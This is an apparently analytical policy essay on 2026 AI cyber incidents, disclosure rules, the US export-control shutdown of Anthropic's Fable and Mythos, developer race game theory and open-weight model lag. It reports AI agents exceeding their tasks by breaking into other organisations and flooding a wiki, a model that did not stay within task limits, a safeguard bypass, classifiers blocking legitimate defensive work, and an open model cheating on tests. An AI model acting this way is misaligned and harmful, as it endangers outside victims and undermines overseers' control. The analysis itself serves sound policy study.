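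That was 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the incident and then at least 29 more to tell the agency. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A month looks long for that work, since Services Australia opened the email after about 36 hours and confirmed the flaw four days later. But OpenAI was probably also sorting through many other cases from the same search. An earlier, less certain warning would have let the agency take the site offline before 15 September.

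The government was slow too. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email. In the meantime, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A short delay is reasonable while a victim repairs its systems, but the security chief's plan shows that victims can want secrecy as well.

### Why did disclosure take so long?

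Poor detection explains part of the delay. Hugging Face announced the attack within days because it had noticed the intruders itself. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, so it could not be disclosed until OpenAI searched its records. Some of OpenAI's incidents became public only because outsiders found them. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* gives the example of an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, which OpenAI acknowledged after others had reported it.

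OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a disused German site for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, so late detection does not explain the delay. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described publicly. The distinction is real, since the posts did far less harm than a break-in. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, at a time when another bad story would have hurt it, which is consistent with a commercial motive but does not prove one.

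Legal risk may also encourage silence, although OpenAI said its lawyers had not discouraged an investigation of the wiki posts. Australia is examining whether the Medicare break-in was a crime. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

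OpenAI's objection is reasonable. The company admitted in its own report that it had missed early signs, and the state now alleges much the same. If the developer that publishes most is the first to be sued, others may publish less. But California is suing over how OpenAI ran its tests, and a company should not escape such a lawsuit by writing a frank report afterwards. One compromise would be to bar prosecutors from using a report as evidence if it was made promptly, while letting them prove the same facts in other ways.

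Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, while hiding it would cost nothing unless outsiders found out, in which case it would cost $20 million. A developer that cares only about money will disclose if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 50%. If a penalty for hiding incidents raised the $20 million to $100 million, the developer would disclose if it thought the chance was above 10%. Researchers who look for incidents independently, like those who found the wiki posts, also give developers more reason to disclose because they make exposure more likely.

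### What must developers report?

OpenAI published voluntary rules on 16 September, together with six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

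The rules are therefore loosest for the incidents that matter most. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare break-in was missing from the six reports, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month, and suggests that the slow track was the reason. OpenAI does promise an initial notice "as soon as possible" when an incident affects somebody outside the company. The good reasons for not publishing details before a victim has repaired its systems do not apply to telling the victim. Separate deadlines would help. The developer could warn the victim within days, even if some facts were uncertain, and tell the public after the repair or at a fixed date, much as people who find software flaws do.

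OpenAI also said that no industry-wide standard existed for disclosing such behaviour. The Next Web points out that the company had already signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers part of it. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer that becomes aware of an incident has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. The wiki posts don't clearly fit either category, so the code may not have required OpenAI to report them.

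California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Jacobs gives autonomous cyberattacks as an example of what the law covers (*California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). But most of the law's incident categories involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that only exposes data may not count. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. In the example above, the developer discloses once the chance of exposure reaches 50%, and this penalty would lower that threshold only to about 48%.

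Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI itself asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits this description, which suggests that OpenAI saw a gap in California's existing law.

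New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Like the Californian and European rules, it requires developers to report to officials, which does not by itself ensure that the victim learns of a break-in. An Australian agency could be unaware of a break-in that a developer had reported on time to officials in Sacramento or Brussels.

All three deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. A company that searches billions of runs will find incidents and look worse than one that never searches its old records and so may have nothing to report. In a large company, one team can also know something that another doesn't, as happened at OpenAI in May. A duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI proposed, would make it harder for a developer to avoid reporting by not looking.

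Further rules may follow. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members of the US Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. OpenAI says it is working on a way to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Australia plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027.

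## What happens when a government restricts a model?

A government can also cut off access to a model that it considers dangerous. The United States did so on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American companies may send abroad, to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's action as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

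### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched the two models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but the public version, Fable, has much stricter safeguards. Amazon researchers soon found a way around those safeguards, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, according to two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says Amazon called officials that night to share its report, possibly in a separate call.

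The Decoder, citing Axios, says that at least five other companies had contacted senior officials by Friday morning. The government then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but Anthropic refused. The order arrived at about 5.20 that afternoon and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Fable was offline by ten that night.

On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and included their foreign staff and Anthropic's. Until then, Anthropic's foreign employees had been barred from the models whose safeguards the company was trying to repair. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, so officials kept some influence over who got it.

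### How dangerous was the bypass?

Officials saw a threat to national security. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of their case, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had got past Fable's safeguards, that the result amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that officials also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

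Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June, the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

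Anthropic also explained that a bypass need not be serious, because Fable's classifiers are deliberately cautious and block a safety margin of requests around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets past the classifiers may reach only that margin, and Anthropic maintains that this is what happened.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's results were unremarkable, but weaker evidence about how far the same method could have gone. Success on a task that every model can do does not show whether Fable would have helped with tasks that only Mythos can do. Two outside opinions favour Anthropic, though both reached the public with some involvement from the company. Katie Moussouris, the security consultant who criticised the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Anthropic also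 says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier will block the next one. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* predicts that it will make Fable even harder to use for defence. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the fix makes defenders' work harder while taking almost nothing away from attackers.

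The dispute also had a political history. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, writes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. That is hard to explain if the bypass was the only concern. But Anthropic had itself said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

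### Who should hear about a safeguard failure first?

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its models to cloud customers, but it also develops competing models. Amazon lost some business in the shutdown, which could also have reduced the value of its stake. This counts against the idea that it simply wanted to hurt a rival. It is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests. Other people could check the finding without knowing Amazon's motives.

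The case for telling the developer first is stronger for a model that runs on the developer's computers than for ordinary software, because the developer can fix the safeguard for every user at once without anyone installing an update. The private period can therefore last days instead of months. Anthropic had at most two days, since Fable launched on Tuesday and Jassy spoke to officials on Thursday.

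But a developer loses money when it withdraws a model, so it has a reason to play down the danger. Officials may also know from intelligence work that somebody is trying to exploit the weakness. Telling political officials first is also risky, because they may be unable to judge a technical report quickly, and a competitor could exploit their alarm. A finder could instead tell the developer and a technical body such as CAISI at the same time. If the technical body found that the bypass exposed skills that weaker models lack, it could recommend immediate withdrawal. Otherwise, the developer would have a few days to fix the weakness.

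Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant bypasses. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a provision on exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos's reported abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner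 in the world.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. An Indian engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa would therefore need a licence to receive the technology. The rule does not count permanent residents as foreign.

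This rule fits a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. Some Anthropic employees work with the weights directly, but customers never receive them. Customers use the model remotely, by sending requests and getting answers. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

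Commerce could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that experts can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could also argue that dangerous answers might themselves count as technology, but the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face, while the essay calls the backing for the order novel and uncertain. An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

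Anthropic could not apply the order user by user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address suggests where people are, but not their citizenship. Many requests also come from other programs. Suppose 200 employees use an internal tool that reaches the model through a single access key. Anthropic sees one customer, and only the employer knows which of the 200 are foreign. Mondaq points out that the employer could also break the rules through such indirect use.

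With more time, Commerce could have asked employers to certify their users or limited the order to particular countries. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia. Apart from people who had evaded that ban, most of those who lost access were therefore Americans, foreigners living in America, and people in countries the United States does not regard as adversaries.

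### What attackers and defenders lost

Fable had strict safeguards and Mythos 5 was open only to vetted users, so the order mainly deprived attackers of whatever the bypass offered. Defenders lost access to the full abilities of Mythos 5 for two weeks in the United States and for longer abroad. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, by keepingpacenews, describes an open letter whose signatories warned that the restriction weakened American defenders and did little to constrain adversaries.

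The simple race between attackers and defenders gives a rough idea of how much harm a short suspension does. With the same invented rates as before, defenders who search ten times faster have a 9% chance of finding a given flaw within 18 days, compared with 1% at their old speed. They can still find it later, so the delay matters only if attackers find it first. Attackers have about a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw in those 18 days without a fast model, and about 5% with one. A short suspension therefore does little harm if it keeps the capability from attackers, but about ten times as much if they have another model that is just as good.

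The actual loss was probably smaller, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Fable's users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, and Glasswing members apparently kept the earlier Mythos Preview. Switching still took work, and businesses that had built Fable into their products had no warning.

The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they knew how serious the bypass was. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the government's case as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. Suppose a suspension costs users $200 million, while leaving criminals with an unrestricted Mythos for the same period would cost $5 billion. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if the chance that the bypass removes every restriction is above 4%, and officials could reasonably have put it higher on the first evening.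 But this justifies a suspension only until somebody has tested the bypass. An eighteen-day suspension is hard to defend on these grounds unless the tests took that long or pointed to a greater danger than Anthropic has described.

### Can a country depend on a model that another can switch off?

British and French defenders lost access along with everyone else. In a draft paper that has not been peer reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that if the strongest models become important for finding flaws and stopping intruders, access to them is part of a country's cyber defence. The June order showed that Washington can withdraw that access within hours. The United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Attackers can use stolen accounts or models they have downloaded, so a country could lose the best tools for defence while still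 facing attackers who have nearly the same ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the models to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Building a rival to the strongest AI models would be much harder, because the cost of training them has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws about 25 to 35 times as much.

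Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep an open-weight model on their own machines as a fallback, and regularly test whether they can switch to it. They estimate that national computing capacity for running such models would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, far less than training a leading model. They also recommend that governments negotiate with Washington for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They advise against letting any of these measures displace updates, password security and monitoring, which probably provide more protection for the same money.

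A downloaded model is a limited substitute for a restricted one. The open-weight Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at writing exploits, and its maker recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. It could still sort alerts or review code, so losing access to the best models would weaken a country's defences but not remove them.

One objection is that export controls on AI cannot last, because capable models will spread anyway, as strong encryption did in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a control can do real harm for months as it slowly fails. Another objection is that AI's cyber skills may stop improving, in which case an older model would be good enough. They would welcome that but think it unwise to plan on it. Some people also regard the June controls as an aberration. Those controls did end quickly, but governments tend to reuse a power once they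 have found that it works.

Another objection is that other countries benefit when American firms have the models. A British hospital running Windows is safer if Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw, even if nobody in Britain can use Mythos. Mosk measured an increase in disclosures at the firms with access, which shows that this benefit could be large. But it does not extend to software written in Britain or to a badly configured hospital network, which somebody who can get into those systems has to check. Direct access to the models therefore matters most for code and networks that American vendors never see.

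Some European bodies had reportedly gained access through Glasswing shortly before the order. After the shutdown, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The EU wants to raise €200 billion for AI, including money for four or five computing centres with about 100,000 processors each, but it will have to import the processors.

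Even Britain's close working relationship with Anthropic has not guaranteed it access to the company's models. According to a later headline carried by ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. AISI did test the model behind Mythos 5.2. The headline gives no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1, so it is not evidence that Washington required this.

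### Requests and rules after June

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without an order, and told the government who they were. Mayer Brown's summary quotes the company, without naming it, as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the coming weeks. A limited first release is less disruptive than a recall because nobody depends on the model yet, and it gives defenders a short head start.

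But two weeks after the order to Anthropic, a developer had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing a request. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up only voluntary reviews, and Compliance Week notes that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. An informal request also gives outsiders no published criteria to check and no formal decision to challenge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models if the law guarded against political favouritism. Anthropic objected to the June order because it lacked a fair and transparent process.

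A published rule followed in November, but it covers chips rather than models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in China, Macau and certain other countries, or with a parent company there, may no longer rent large amounts of advanced computing power from data centres anywhere unless someone in the supply chain has a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centres already providing such access have 90 days to get a licence.

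The rule names countries, sets a numerical threshold and invites public comment, none of which the June letter did. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also departs from Commerce's old advice that providing computing power is not an export. That could make it easier for Commerce to argue that using a model is an export too. The rule does not assure allied countries that they will keep access to American models.

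## Does competition between developers undo their restraint?

Governments ordered or requested some of the limits on AI models in 2026, but developers adopted most of them voluntarily. A developer that holds a model back loses sales, and the public gains little safety if a rival soon sells an equally dangerous one. The rival faces the same problem. Whether restraint lasts depends partly on how much each company expects to gain by releasing first and lose by releasing last.

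### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have each trained a model that is good at writing exploits. Each can release its model only to vetted defenders or to everyone. The table gives invented profits in billions of dollars, with the developer's own profit first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Developer releases | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

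Releasing earns a company 8 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival releases. Releasing is therefore best whatever the rival does, so the two companies release and each earn 3, although each would have earned 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each company would do better by breaking it.

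Now suppose the courts make a developer that releases its model pay $2.5 billion for the damage criminals do with it. Releasing alone then earns $5.5 billion, less than the $6 billion each company earns if both hold. But if the rival releases, releasing still earns $0.5 billion and holding earns nothing. Each company would therefore hold if it were sure the other would too. This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

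With these numbers, a developer should hold if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold. If the damages were $2.2 billion, it would need to be 80% sure. Below $2 billion the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and above $3 billion holding is best whatever the rival does. Between those amounts the game is a stag hunt because, in this example, falling behind costs more than getting ahead earns. If getting ahead earned more than falling behind cost, a moderate liability would lead one company to release and the other to hold.

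Losses that both developers share have a different effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone past a safety threshold. In the table, this would mean that a release by either developer costs both of them, say, $5 billion each. Releasing alone would then earn only $3 billion, so each would prefer to hold if the other does. But if the rival has already released, the loss occurs either way and a developer that also releases keeps some of its sales, so no shared loss, however large, can make holding the best choice.

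Most of the harm from a cyber-capable model falls on hospitals, banks and other outsiders, so a developer may count little of it as its own loss. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that firms would find it easier to slow down together if they took some of society's losses into account. Liability can make them do so, and so can fear of regulation, since an alarming incident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them.

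The table also leaves out how one release affects the next. A company that releases a model early may provoke its rival to do the same next time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses this point to dispute that the race to build artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing may not be in even a selfish actor's interest if it is dangerous and makes opponents more likely to race. There is some evidence that people respond this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players reacted to their opponent's previous move, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They were playing a simplified game, but the result suggests that the developer that has fallen behind is the one most likely to abandon restraint.

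### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, equal to its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, describes a further parameter, enmity (e). A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

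If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. If it chose more safety, the second team could profitably cut its own and overtake. At e = 0.5, the same lead is enough for full safety.

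More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's margin tends to shrink. Suppose e = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. If every team knows all the capabilities, the winner's safety averages 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five. Surprisingly, safety is higher if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Two teams then each choose 0.5, and five each choose 0.2. Teams that can see that a race is close have more reason to cut safety than teams that can't. The danger is smaller if skill matters more than risk-taking. When capabilities range from 0 to 2, the winner's safety averages 0.58 with two fully informed teams.

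Several of these assumptions don't hold for cyber-capable models. There is no single winner, companies release new models every few months, and criminals could misuse the runner-up's model too. Developers can also add some safeguards after training, so safety need not slow them down as much. But a lead still gives a developer room to be cautious, and rivals can still see from published test scores how close they are. Publishing those scores may therefore speed up the race, even though it helps banks prepare for new models.

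### What the developers did in 2026

Anthropic had that kind of lead in April. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had first planned to release Mythos in February but put off wide access for four months to build better safeguards, according to iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*. This is his own account, but the public version's arrival in June fits it. Safety is the most natural explanation for the delay, and Mythos Preview's large lead over its rivals let Anthropic wait without falling behind.

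OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified users a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and GPT-5.5 followed the same month. Anthropic had expected many companies to match Mythos within six to twelve months, but SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GPT-5.6 overtook Mythos Preview on ExploitBench about three months after the announcement. Rivalry probably explains much of this speed, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept its strongest defensive tools for vetted users or why, at the government's request, it first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group.

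It is harder to tell why Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after saying its safeguards were not ready. GPT-5.5 had already narrowed the gap and GPT-5.6 was only weeks away, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to hurry. But it also launched Fable with safeguards so cautious that they blocked legitimate work, which a company concerned only with sales would have avoided. The public evidence is not enough to separate the commercial motive from the concern for safety. Competition may have hastened the release, but government pressure took the model offline three days later.

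In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of Anthropic's updates to Fable and Mythos. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had paused the model a month earlier because it triggered the company's safety rules. OpenAI added safeguards because of the model's Critical rating for cyber risk, but still released it. OpenAI would have lost customers to Anthropic by waiting longer, though the timing alone does not prove that this was why it went ahead.

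The pauses in training fit the prisoner's dilemma least well. After their agents had broken into other organisations, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. Each company gave up time that its rival could have used. Safety is the most likely reason, but the companies also acted partly out of self-interest, because a developer whose agents attack a stranger's computers faces lawsuits and investigations, much as in the game with liability.

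The pauses were also short. About eleven weeks after the first Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on cyber work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that this made the model less useful than its predecessor for permitted security tasks. OpenAI also cut its prices by 20%, to $8 per million tokens (units of text) sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it writes. Anthropic cut Fable 5.2 to the same prices that month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The companies were competing hard for ordinary customers while both restricted cyber work.

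They can do this as long as safeguards keep exploit-writing apart from the skills that most customers pay for. In OpenAI's early tests, the GPT-6.2 models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, which gave some reason to doubt that safeguards could keep the two apart. OpenAI then adjusted the models' refusals. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, also had reasons not to wait too long. Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company had tested its new models for longer, but that "pacing is not like pausing".

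Neither company gave the public access to its strongest cyber capabilities without safeguards, although the simple prisoner's dilemma predicts that both would. Rivalry seems to have shortened delays more than it weakened restrictions. But this evidence covers only two companies over eight months, and both were under government scrutiny and could control their models after release.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

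A developer that publishes a model's weights can't restrict it afterwards. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, and TechInformed confirms that it later published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which is made by the Chinese company Z.ai and had been the best open-weight model in June. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated company network, Kimi K3 finished one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2.

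Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network's designers also put in a route for attackers to find. Still, anyone can now download a model able to take over at least some weakly defended networks once it has access.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates each open-weight model's lag by finding an older closed model with similar results. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. These comparisons give a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model that had been released seven months earlier and was not among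 the leaders even then, so its lag there was more than seven months.

AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Newer results suggest that the lag has not shrunk further. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open models have been four months behind on average since January.

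*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once in tests by the company Irregular, and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, so it might do worse on private code it has never seen.

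How far open-weight models lag also depends on the skill. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that these freely available models had closed the gap, which was a fair claim about finding some flaws. The security company Semgrep tested models on a common flaw in which a program shows people data they have no right to see. On a score that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, GLM-5.2 got 39% and the best Claude model got 37%. But Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that Mythos stood out for turning flaws into working exploits and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". Kimi K3 later failed to achieve full code execution on ExploitBench, which supports his view.

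The Decoder suggests that distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. If closed models refuse to write exploits for the public, imitators have few examples to copy. In that case, restricting a model would slow open-weight developers as well as criminals. Amodei has a related worry that copying could transfer dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

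Meanwhile, the closed models have kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a better-protected simulated network, which had no attack route planted in it, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful attack was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities by March or April 2027.

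### What does restraint buy?

Holding back a closed model may not slow open-weight developers, but it gives defenders a head start that lasts until those developers catch up. Defenders have to find flaws and get the fixes installed within that time. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to go from a private report to an installed fix, which would use up most of the head start.

The table shows how long defenders can search before it is too late to install a fix. The figures in brackets are the shares of flaws they would find and fix in time if finding a given flaw takes them six months on average. That is the faster search rate in the earlier race between attackers and defenders.

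| Head start | Fix takes 1 month | Fix takes 3 months | Fix takes 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months (39%) | 1 month (15%) | None (0%) |
| 7 months | 6 months (63%) | 4 months (49%) | 2 months (28%) |

Getting fixes installed a month sooner helps as much as extending the head start by a month. It may also be easier, because it doesn't depend on what a rival in another country does. The remaining flaws won't automatically be exploited, since attackers still have to find them once they have a similar model. But Tuskira's figures are rough estimates for large organisations, and many of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers seem to have taken longer to fix.

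The head start can also end before open models catch up. Suppose each developer with a model like Mythos has a 5% chance every month of letting attackers use it freely, through theft, a failed safeguard or a careless release. With one such developer, the chance that attackers still lack such a model after six months is 74%. With three it is 40%, and with five it is 21%. One company's restraint therefore does less to delay attackers as more companies catch up, even if all are equally careful.

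A short head start can still help if defenders spend it on the software that most people use. The 13 firms in Mosk's study disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, or roughly 1,400 in the three months before GPT-5.6 overtook Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Mosk also finds that they disclosed about twice as many flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password. Many browsers and phones install updates automatically, so the one-month column is closer to these firms' situation. For factories and hospitals with old equipment, even the five-month column may be optimistic.

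Supporters of open models object that defenders are waiting for them too. When Hugging Face tried to use closed models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts this case and describes a July letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Some of the signatories profit when others build on open models, but Hugging Face's experience supports the argument. Vetted access would have solved the problem only if the company had arranged it before the attack.

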